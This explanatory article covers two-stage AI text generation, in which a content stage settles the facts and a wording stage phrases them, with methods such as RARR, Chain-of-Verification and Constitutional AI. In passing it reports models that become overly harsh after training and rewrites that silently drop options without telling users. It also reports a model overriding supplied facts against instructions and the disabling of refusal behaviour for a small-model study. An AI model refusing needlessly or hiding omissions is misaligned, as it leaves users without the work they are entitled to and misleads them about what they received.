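# Separating what an AI system says from how it says it

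## What it means to separate content from wording

A computer program that writes text has to determine what to tell the reader and how to word it. Many AI systems do both at once, while others use separate steps. In those systems, a content stage determines which claims are true, supported or permitted, and a wording stage then turns that content into the text a reader sees, or rewrites an existing draft. A system with both stages is a two-stage system, whether it uses one model or two. Engineers build such systems for several reasons, including cost and control over tone. The reason discussed here is honesty, meaning whether readers come away believing what the system has grounds to tell them.

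### The older text-generation programs

The split between content and wording is much older than chatbots. Researchers in natural language generation, the study of programs that put information into words, took it for granted for decades. The working programs of the 1990s produced business letters and weather reports from data. According to Reiter in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, almost all of them performed the same tasks. Content determination picks the information to communicate, usually while a text planner puts it in order. Sentence planning divides the information among sentences and adds pronouns and linking words, for example by combining two sentences about a patient's blood pressure and blood sugar into one. Realization then produces grammatical English. Reiter wrote that the sentence-planning operations "do not change the information content of the text", and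 much of the later argument is about whether that is true.

Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, follow one case through the whole sequence. A monitor in a newborn intensive care unit records a baby's heart rate. The program searches the trace for events that matter, finds three brief drops, and leaves out nearly everything else. It then puts the drops in time order, groups them into a single message, chooses a verb and a way of referring to the drops, and produces a sentence.

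In the systems that Reiter surveyed in 1994, in *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, information moved through these modules in only one direction. Developers chose this design largely for practical reasons. They could reuse a module in another program, and rules that went straight from data to finished text were too complicated to write by hand.

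The arrangement had a known weakness called the "generation gap", where an early choice can have effects that nobody sees until the sentences are written. Gatt and Krahmer mention a program that settles on an order for its sentences, but the order turns out to be ambiguous once the sentences are written. Word choice caused similar trouble. A weather program with the time 00:00 in its data could write "midnight", "late evening" or just "evening", and readers will not all take those to mean the same hour. So even in programs with fixed data and hand-written rules, the late steps could affect what a reader understood.

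### Why language models made the split a choice again

Neural networks removed the practical need for separate steps, because a network given enough examples can learn to go directly from data to text. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared step-by-step systems with direct ones. Both were trained on small sets of facts paired with texts expressing them. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a football manager, "club" and the name of a club. Five of the fifteen subject areas appeared only in the test, and the separate modules did badly on these. The modules that ordered the facts matched a human ordering 56% of the time on familiar subjects but only about 10% on new ones, and an early error like this damages every later step. The step-by-step systems still produced better texts overall and coped better with unfamiliar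 subjects. These models were small by present standards and the result does not carry over to current ones, but it suggests that the split had some value beyond convenience.

A large language model goes further than those direct systems. It learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by repeating that prediction. It has no separate step for listing claims before writing sentences. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, write that rule-based programs tend to be correct but stilted, while neural ones tend to be fluent but not always correct, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee both. A designer who wants to settle content before wording now has to add that step and justify it.

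Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is further training that turns the model into an assistant, typically beginning with sample answers for it to imitate. Preference training is post-training that moves the model toward answers judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the judges' choices, and its scores are used to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model.

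The answers judges prefer are often true, but they need not be. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviews results in which preference training cut the rate at which a model added information absent from the text it was given, from 41% for the older GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. In another experiment, training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation scores but left its score on a knowledge test almost unchanged. Türkoğlu advises testing accuracy separately from how helpful an answer sounds.

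Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, often out of the user's sight. It began as a prompting technique. One large Google model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when its prompt included worked examples. Developers have since trained models to reason this way without examples. Chain of thought matters here because it lets a model work out content before it words an answer.

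### What the content stage settles, and where the cut falls

A content stage can decide what is true, or at least what the evidence supports, and it can decide what the system may tell a particular reader. Van Deemter and Reiter, in *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*, describe a case where the system may have to withhold something the evidence supports. A program summarises the condition of sick babies for friends and relatives. One reader is an elderly grandmother with a heart condition, and the data show that the baby may die. Van Deemter and Reiter think the program probably should not tell her, since the news could trigger a heart attack. The fact is not in doubt here, so the decision to withhold it is about permission. A system could get either decision right and the other wrong.

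Designers can also choose when to separate the two stages, and one option is to do it while the system is answering. The method in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) does this for settings such as customer service, where a reply must give an exact order number in an empathetic or formal tone. Software first moves the factual items into a knowledge graph, a structured record of things and their relations. The language model then writes in the required tone, and the software puts the items back. This protects only the items in the graph, so a reply could give the correct order number and still promise a refund that nobody approved.

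Another option is to separate the stages while producing training data, so that the finished model learns from texts that have already been through both. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning against search results and labelled the steps by reliability. They then had GPT-5 revise the model's answers by removing or softening whatever rested on unreliable steps, without adding anything. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the average factuality score rose from about 68% to about 80%. GPT-5 also checked its own revisions and found 96% of the revised answers fully supported by the original reasoning and answer. It did not find the other 4% fully supported, which suggests that an editor told only to remove and soften can still leave text that goes beyond its source.

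The separation can also be between a model's hidden reasoning and its visible answer. The model that Luo and colleagues trained labels each step of its reasoning for reliability, then writes an answer that relies on the reliable steps. This lets it explore freely before committing to anything in the answer. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which steps the model marked as doubtful.

### Five kinds of distortion

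A distortion is a difference between what the content stage settled and what a reader would take from the final text. An invented drug trial shows the forms it can take. In the trial, 2 of the 200 adults who take a drug fall ill, compared with 4 of the 200 who take a placebo. The content stage settles those counts and the conclusion that a difference this small could be due to chance.

| Kind of distortion | What happens | A sentence that does it |
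|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | The text contradicts a settled claim | "Ten adults on the placebo fell ill." |
| Changed certainty | A claim reads as firmer or weaker than the content stage settled | "The trial proved that the drug prevents the illness." |
| Omission | The text leaves out something that would alter the reader's conclusion | "Fewer adults fell ill on the drug." |
| Added implication | The reader infers a claim that no sentence states and nobody settled | "Of the 200 adults on the drug, 198 stayed well." |
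| Misleading emphasis | The claims hold, but their presentation makes something look larger or smaller than it is | "The drug halves the risk." |

The sentence about the 198 adults is accurate, but it suggests that the drug kept them well, even though 196 of the 200 on the placebo also stayed well.

"Halves the risk" accurately describes the counts. The rate of illness was 2% on the placebo (4 in 200) and 1% on the drug (2 in 200). The relative reduction, which is the difference divided by the placebo rate, is 50%. The absolute reduction is 1 percentage point, or one fewer case per hundred people. A fall from 40% to 20% would also halve the risk, but it would matter far more to a patient. Neither figure accounts for chance. If the drug did nothing, each of the six cases would be about equally likely to occur in either group, and a split at least as uneven as four to two would appear in about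 two out of three such trials.

These differences in phrasing can change decisions, including those of professionals. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013) asked Swedish general practitioners at a series of lectures whether they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Of the 132 who answered, 68% said yes. When the same effect was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% of 136 said yes. The design was loose, since the same audiences heard both versions, always with the relative one first. The relative version also left out the starting risk, so the two versions differed in information as well as emphasis. An earlier systematic review, cited in the trial protocol *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative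 format of the Summary-of-Findings*, also found that people saw relative reductions as larger and more persuasive than absolute ones.

Not every change of framing has an effect. In one of the trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 participants read a health summary that framed its results either positively or negatively, and the framing made no difference to how effective they thought the treatment was.

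Restating a claim can make it sound less certain or more certain. The labelling guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of AI summaries, counts a summary as hedging when it keeps a document's claim but weakens it. The opposite fault, leaving out doubts, is common in human writing. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, use the term "uncertainty laundering" for cases where doubts in the research disappear from the public message. They also show how a careful-sounding sentence can mislead. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. A reader could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and not found it, or that they had not yet looked.

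The five kinds overlap, and researchers have no agreed classification scheme. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) finds that researchers are still unclear about how to classify even false additions and omissions. Omissions are especially hard to classify because any readable text leaves things out. Van Deemter and Reiter add that nobody can yet score a text's overall truthfulness, since there is no way to weigh one error against another. Distortion is judged against the settled content, which may itself be wrong. If the trial staff miscounted, a wording stage that reports their count exactly does not distort it, but the reader is still misinformed.

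### The disagreement

The case for separation often starts from preference training. When judges reward whole answers, training acts on the facts and the phrasing together, and a false answer can win because it is more pleasing than the true one. If an earlier step has already fixed the claims, the wording stage can make the answer more agreeable without changing them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, offer some evidence that this can work. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The original solutions were right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten ones 56.9%. But the answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, so it is easy to see whether it has changed. The drug trial has no such number, and a rewrite could keep all the counts and still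 leave the reader with the wrong idea.

The opposing view is that honesty is lost at the wording stage, because that is where a model chooses between "halves the risk" and "one fewer case per hundred", and keeps or drops the remark about chance. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly change the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Some critics conclude that a single model should be responsible for both the facts and what readers will infer from them.

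The two sides disagree on four questions. The first is whether meaning survives rewording when there is no single number to compare. The second is whether the wording stage has goals of its own, such as pleasing the reader, that it acquired in training. The third is whether what the system knows reaches the reader, including its uncertainty about six cases in four hundred people. The fourth is whether a check on the final text can catch a misleading sentence like "the drug halves the risk", which agrees with every count in the record.

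## The case for settling facts in a separate step

A language model's training data contains many examples of how a biography or a news report is usually structured, but it may contain a particular date only a handful of times. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes models as having good "procedural" knowledge of what to discuss and how to present it, while struggling to memorise "factoid" knowledge. Such a model will often write a well-organised paragraph with a wrong date in it. People who favour separation conclude that getting the date right is a different job from writing the paragraph and needs its own step.

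A separate step can also use evidence that the writer never had. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works, most of them on reducing false output without retraining the model. In Huang's view, the value of revising a draft "depends on what the second pass knows that the first did not". A second pass with a search engine or a database can use more information than the first. It is less clear why a second pass that relies only on the same model's memory would do better, although there is some evidence that it does.

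Settling facts in a separate step also lets developers improve them without changing the model that writes, and it lets readers see which source a claim rests on. This step can come after a draft exists or before any prose is written.

### Editing a draft against evidence

RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, takes text from any language model and returns a revised version with a short list of sources. Gao and colleagues built it from ordinary web search and PaLM, a large Google model of the time. They showed PaLM a few worked examples of each step. One of these concerns the nasal cycle. In the draft, the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, and in this way prevents a build-up of mucus. The system handles it as follows:

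1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that might need checking. Here it asks whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. The system repeats this step three times and pools the questions, so that it misses less.
2. A search engine returns five web pages for each question. The system cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one. For "how often", this comes from an article that gives an average of about two hours, based on a small 2016 study.
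3. PaLM works out what answer the draft implies and what answer the snippet implies, and compares them. Forty-five minutes and two hours disagree.
4. If there is a disagreement, PaLM finds the phrase at fault and rewrites it. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours" and the rest stays as it was. The system throws out very large edits, then moves on to the next question with the corrected draft.
5. At the end, the system picks up to five snippets that together best cover the questions, and attaches them as an attribution report.

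The third step stops the editor from changing things for no reason. Gao and colleagues tried the system without it on a passage that said ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned only a general remark that ships' ballast water often carries foreign species. The remark wasn't about that starfish, but the editor still changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

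The correction in the nasal example is itself flawed. The draft's 45 minutes referred to sleep, while the article's two hours is a general average. In the corrected sentence, the nose switches every two hours "when you sleep", which the article does not support. The sentence also omits that the study was small. The researchers wrote this example themselves to show the model what a good correction looks like. Even a careful editor checking one disputed number can easily miss errors in the words around it.

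The way the system phrases a search can also affect what it finds. One draft contained the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." A search for that sentence found an article that supported it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article, in which South Carolina had overtaken California.

### Measuring attribution and preservation

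Gao and colleagues needed a way to score such edits, and their two measures have outlasted the system. Attribution is the share of the revised text that the attached sources support. Write x for the draft, y for the revised text and A for the attribution report. Then:

Attribution(y, A) = the average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". It is 1 if a reader would accept the statement "According to A, s", and 0 otherwise. A sentence with one unsupported detail therefore scores 0. AIS measures support, not truth, because a source can be wrong or, as with the peaches, out of date.

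Preservation is how far the revised text keeps the draft's intent and wording:

Preservation(x, y) = Intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Intent is 1 if human judges decide that the revision fully keeps the draft's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn x into y. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 170-character passage takes seven such edits. If the judges decide the intent is intact, preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

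Both measures are necessary because an editor could get an attribution score of 1 by replacing the draft with a page from the web. The page supports everything in the new text, but the answer the user wanted is gone. Gao and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean, 2ap / (a + p), where a is attribution and p is preservation. The pasted page has p = 0, so it scores 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

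Milder forms of this cheating turned up in their experiments. One draft about a pay commission in India named the judge in charge and said the commission was created in 2014 and issued its report in 2016. The report actually came out in 2015, and RARR changed only that year. EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, cut the draft to a single sentence giving the year of creation. That sentence was fully supported but left out most of the information the draft was meant to give.

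The main comparison used 150 test passages of each of three kinds: answers to factual questions, chains of reasoning, and dialogue replies. EFEC used the same evidence as RARR. The third system, Google's dialogue model LaMDA, found its own evidence, so its starting figures differ. Each cell shows the percentage of fully supported sentences before and after editing, then the percentage of passages that kept their intent.

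| Text | EFEC | LaMDA | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 → 48.3; intent 16.0 | 18.3 → 30.4; intent 26.0 | 35.4 → 43.4; intent 90.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 51.7; intent 6.0 | 15.8 → 27.0; intent 40.0 | 24.5 → 31.5; intent 92.6 |
| Dialogue replies | 13.2 → 48.7; intent 39.7 | 16.0 → 27.1; intent 21.3 | 13.2 → 28.3; intent 95.6 |

RARR kept the original intent at least 90% of the time, compared with 6–40% for EFEC and LaMDA. Gao and colleagues report that its largest gain in attribution was 13 points, though their dialogue results show a gain of 15. EFEC gained more on every kind of text, but it rewrote most of the text to do so. The comparison is a little unfair, since EFEC was not designed for long passages and LaMDA was not designed to preserve the original text.

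These results are now old, and they were modest in absolute terms. After RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. Better results were possible, since the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the sources supported everything and still reached a preservation score of 88%.

An editor of this kind is good at removing errors that a source openly contradicts, particularly wrong names and numbers. It does worse in several other situations:

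- The evidence can be beside the point. A drama series had aired on NBC, but the search found a page offering it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. RARR changed NBC to MeTV and kept the original dates.
- A correction can undermine a later sentence. RARR learned from a web page that Homer Simpson has four fingers on each hand and fixed the number. It left in place the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.
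- The search can find nothing useful. RARR then tends to keep the claim, even an invented one.
- The error can lie in what a sentence implies. "John ate some of the cookies" suggests that some were left, and Gao and colleagues leave open which implications of this sort a system should check.

In the invented drug trial, such an editor would change "ten" to "four" in "ten adults on the placebo fell ill" once it found the trial report. It would have no reason to change "the drug halves the risk", because that claim matches the report.

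### Letting the model question its own draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses no outside evidence. A single model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and then writes a final version. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. When it is asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago and leaves her out of the final list.

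The model tends to repeat its draft's mistakes if the draft is in its prompt when it answers the checking questions, so Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several arrangements. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single pass, with the draft included. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a fresh prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. The "factor+revise" version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict.

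They tested these on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. For short biographies, an automatic checker measured the percentage of facts that its sources supported. The plain draft scored 55.9, the joint version 60.8, the factored version 63.7 and factor+revise 71.4. Part of the improvement came from writing less, since the average biography shrank from 16.6 facts in the plain draft to 12.3 with factor+revise. Multiplying these counts by the scores suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

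The tradeoff was worse on lists, such as the one of New York politicians. The best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names by over a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

A second pass can improve an answer even without new information. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the gains by the model's uneven performance across types of question. Only about 17% of the names in its draft lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the single checking questions correctly. Thinking up people born in a given city is harder than recalling where a given person was born. A model can hold the relevant fact but fail to use it while producing a list, and a separate step gives it another chance. Open checking questions worked better than yes-or-no ones, because the model tended to answer yes whether or not the fact was right.

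This design cannot remove an error that the model makes both times. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the method is limited by what the model knows. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the method may confirm wrong answers without outside data, particularly in fields like engineering where details change. Outside data has weaknesses too. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that many correction systems search through a single channel and inherit its gaps.

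Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared the two approaches in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*. They ran both on 819 news summaries from a collection whose makers had altered names and relations, for example by changing "astronomers" to "biologists". Both approaches used GPT-4o-mini, with evidence from the model's own memory, one of three search engines, or the original article. A separate classifier then estimated how likely each corrected summary was to contradict the human-written one.

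With memory alone, the average estimate was 42% for Chain-of-Verification and 40% for RARR. With search results it was between 30% and 41%, and with the original article it dropped to 18% and 19%, respectively. The two methods ask and answer their questions differently, but given the same evidence they removed contradictions about equally well. This fits Huang's claim that the information available to the second pass is what matters.

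RARR stayed close to the summary it was given, while Chain-of-Verification often wrote something new. For the summary about the biologists, which concerned an image from the James Webb Space Telescope, Chain-of-Verification produced a paragraph explaining that the telescope is not designed for biological observations, which makes sense only to someone who has seen the error. When 25 people rated ten examples from each method, RARR averaged 0.68 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54. Some of this difference is due to prompting, since RARR was given six worked examples and Chain-of-Verification was given none.

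Later designs are meant to make the check narrower. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) splits the draft into single facts, searches for evidence on each, and edits only where the evidence conflicts with the draft. *PAVE* (2026) extracts a list of premises from the retrieved text, then tests whether they support the draft's conclusion. The list gives a human auditor something short to inspect. Developers also use the draft-and-revise pattern to decide what a system may say, with written principles in place of evidence.

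### Fixing the facts before the prose

A system can instead gather its facts first. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. This can remove errors caused by missing information, but the model can still depart from the documents. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with retrieved documents added information from elsewhere, ignored the documents, or contradicted them.

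Whether to look for support before or after writing depends partly on what the developer wants. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared models that cite sources as they write with models that add citations to a finished draft. Across four datasets, they found a trade-off between how much of the answer had citations and how often the citations were correct. In both cases, retrieval quality mattered most.

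A stricter approach is to choose the exact passages before writing anything. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps that closely resemble those of text-generation programs from the 1990s. The model copies the relevant spans from the source documents, groups them into clusters, and writes one sentence per cluster, based on that cluster and the sentences so far. Each sentence is cited to the passages in its cluster.

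They compared the three-step method with one in which the Gemini model wrote and cited at the same time. On long answers to questions, an automatic checker found that the citations supported 49.8% of sentences from the write-and-cite method, 78.7% from the three-step method, and 89.3% from a variant that plans and writes in a single step. Citations also shrank from an average of 2,153 tokens per sentence to 65 and 48, respectively. On summaries of several documents, though, support fell from 88.7% with the write-and-cite method to 79.5% with the three-step method and 72.8% with the variant. Some drop is expected, because a whole document is more likely to contain the supporting line than a short extract is. Even so, people checking the facts needed less than half the effort with the short extracts.

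This design removes claims that have no basis in the sources more reliably than retrieval alone. Its particular weakness is that it can leave facts out. Huang notes that a valid fact may never appear if the selection step misses the passage containing it. If the selection step skipped the drug trial's line about chance, the resulting sentences could be faithful to every selected passage and still leave the reader overconfident.

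Arithmetic is the easiest job to hand over to software, which can do it exactly. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small test of this with GPT-4. On 200 school mathematics problems, the model scored 95% whether it reasoned in words or wrote a short program for a computer to run. When the same kind of problem contained numbers of up to seven digits, it scored 64% reasoning in words and 79.5% writing programs. Running a program removes calculation errors but not mistakes in how the model sets up the problem, which presumably account for much of the remaining 20%.

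### Placeholders and the words around them

SymGen, the main proposal from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, goes further and stops the model from writing the values at all. It gives the model a table of data and asks it to write text with references to the table in place of the values. For a basketball report, the model writes "visitor.city" where the name of the visiting team's city should go. Software then looks up the entry and inserts "Portland". The customer-service method that takes order numbers out of a reply and restores them afterwards uses the same idea.

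A value cannot change when software copies it from a table. The model could still refer to the wrong entry, so three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports. Over 99% were right with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Searching the finished text for matching values got only 35–46% right, because many statistics in a game share the same number.

They also asked 60 people to look for errors in reports with and without visible links to the data. People with the links took 20% less time and felt more confident, but they were no more likely to spot an error.

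A placeholder protects only the value it stands for. Suppose the database for the drug trial includes the 50% relative reduction in illness. The model writes "The drug produced a dramatic {relative_reduction} fall in illness", and the reader sees "The drug produced a dramatic 50% fall in illness". The software guarantees the 50%, but not the word "dramatic" or the model's choice of this figure over the absolute reduction of one percentage point. The same placeholder would also fit into "an uncertain 50% fall". Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and call the resulting text "verifiable but incorrect".

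*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) moves the check to the moment of display. Solatorio argues that wrong numbers are often presentation errors, since models sometimes retrieve the right figure and then print another. In PCN, the model attaches an identifier to each number, linking it to an entry in an official dataset. The program that displays the page adds a mark if the number matches that entry, and all other numbers appear without one. Because the display program adds the mark, the model cannot produce a convincing one by typing a tick or the word "verified".

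A policy determines what counts as a match. A hospital might insist on exact doses, while a newspaper might accept "about 6%" for 5.7%. Loose policies can distort comparisons. Rates of 1.4% and 1.6% become 1% and 2% when rounded to whole numbers. If the policy allows such rounding, the protocol would mark both as verified, even though the reader sees one rate as double the other. Solatorio says that the protocol verifies only numbers, and warns that readers may take the mark as a sign that the whole answer is sound. That could happen when a verified 50% appears next to the word "dramatic".

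### Tests on newer models

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how well newer models put settled facts into prose without placeholders. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, they gave nine open-weight models sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, which models are less likely to have memorised, and asked for a few natural sentences on each set. Some sets were true, some had real names and dates swapped around, and some were about invented things. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored how well each text agreed with its facts on a scale from 1 to 5.

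The two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96, and the smallest 3.49. The small models had trouble mostly with Upper Sorbian, and even they averaged 4.70 in English. The large models added unsupported information in under 1% of their texts and left out a fact in about 0.5% or less. False facts lowered the average across all models by only 0.05 points. The judge was somewhat more generous than the human annotators, so the true scores may be lower, but the pattern is encouraging for a design that settles facts first.

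In one exception, a model received the year 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the correct year, despite instructions to use only the facts supplied. The wording stage had replaced a fact from the content stage. Here that corrected an error, but in a system whose database is more recent than its model, the same behaviour would replace current information with old. Scores also fell as the number of facts grew. The judge was looking for added, missing or altered facts, so an adjective like "dramatic" might not have lowered the score.

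Results are much worse when the model has to find and read the evidence itself. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models available in early 2026 in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In programming, an automatic judge looked for invented packages and functions. In the other three areas, models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and the judge opened the sources, including PDFs, to check whether they supported what the model had written. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators about content 88% of the time.

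Web search cut the average rate of unsupported output from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. But the rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming.

For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. A reference fails if the source does not exist or its details are wrong, and content fails if the source does not support the claim.

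| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references but did much less to prevent claims that the cited paper does not support. One model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a question-answering test, but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The test's designers had required answers that do not change over time. Such errors occurred partly because the models could not open many of the papers, which were available only as PDFs.

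These systems searched and wrote in one continuous process, with no separate step to check that a page supported a sentence before the sentence was added. Supporters of separation can fairly say they are asking for this step. But Kochelka and colleagues gave their models short lists of facts that someone else had already extracted, while a content stage working from the open web has to extract the facts itself. If it misreads a paper, a faithful wording stage will repeat the mistake and cite a real paper for it.

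## The case for deciding what is permitted and then rewriting

Even when evidence shows that a claim is true, someone must still decide whether a system should tell it to a particular reader. A hospital may want a chatbot to collect symptoms and leave the diagnosis to a doctor, however good the chatbot's guesses are. People who favour separation suggest writing such rules down and applying them in a separate step after the model drafts a reply. A simple filter would block any draft that breaks a rule, while a rewriting filter edits the draft so that the user still gets an answer.

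One argument for this approach is that written rules are easier to inspect than what preference training has taught a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that developers typically train on tens of thousands of human judgements, and no one can summarise their combined effect. A regulator or a customer can read a page of rules and object to one of them. Rules in a separate step should also be quicker to change. If the hospital decides that its chatbot may now discuss doses, an engineer can update that step without changing the writing model.

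Written rules can also cover faulty wording that a fact-checker would pass, such as "the drug halves the risk" in the invented drug trial. A rule that every relative reduction must appear next to the absolute reduction would force a change to that sentence.

The main risk also differs from that of fact-checking. A fact-checker mostly replaces claims that its sources contradict, whereas a permission step may remove true claims. Readers who don't know that something is missing may take the answer as complete instead of looking elsewhere for the rest.

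### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind came from the AI company Anthropic in December 2022. Bai and colleagues started with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful and nothing else, so it went along with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, including one that asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The procedure was as follows:

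1. The model drafts a reply. Here it recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which does not exist.
2. Software adds a request to identify ways in which the reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, which points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. A second request tells the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
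4. The model then critiques and revises its revision in the same way, for four rounds in all.

Bai and colleagues called each pair of requests a principle and the whole list a constitution. They wrote 16 principles about harm, many of them similar, and the software drew one at random for each round. They described their choice of principles as ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should eventually redo it.

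They then took a model that had only been pre-trained and trained it on the original prompts and their revisions, leaving out the drafts and critiques. The training data included four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, or about 730,000 in total, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. A second phase used reinforcement learning. A model compared pairs of answers under a randomly drawn principle, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm.

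The finished model answers in one step, with no draft or critique to inspect. The separation existed only while Anthropic was making the training data, so the method gives only limited support to the argument for separate rules. A developer who changes a principle has to generate new data and retrain the writing model, though without paying for new human labels. The published principles also show only what the developer intended, and the model may learn something else. Bai and colleagues found that too much training in the second phase made models overly harsh, or led them to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

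Anthropic wanted refusals to be open. Its earlier assistant often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", because the people judging its answers had rewarded evasion. If a user asks the new model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it declines and explains why.

Partial removals are harder to notice. The rewriting request in the wifi example includes an instruction to remove harmful content but none to mention the removal. If a draft listed five options and the revision kept four, the user would see what looked like a full list. A model trained on such revisions may never write the fifth option, so even the developer would have no fuller draft to compare the answer with.

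### Whether the critique matters

A critique could make the process easier to inspect, since it gives a reason for each change. To test whether it also improved the result, Bai and colleagues compared revisions that followed a critique with revisions the model made directly, and scored both with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. The critique helped smaller models but made no noticeable difference to larger ones.

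They also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. They kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. However, if a model revises well after a bad critique, the critique doesn't reliably show why the text changed.

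Harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision, mostly in the first, while helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness, though they expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions.

A later test on small models gave the critique a larger role. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of draft, critique and revision on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They delivered the revisions as replies instead of training on them, which made this a true two-stage system. They first disabled each model's tendency to refuse, by suppressing a pattern in its internal activity, so that any improvement would come from the critique and revision. They then tested the models on 90 harmful prompts from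 a standard benchmark.

The two models based on Meta's Llama improved most. One of them, which DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful reply more effective.

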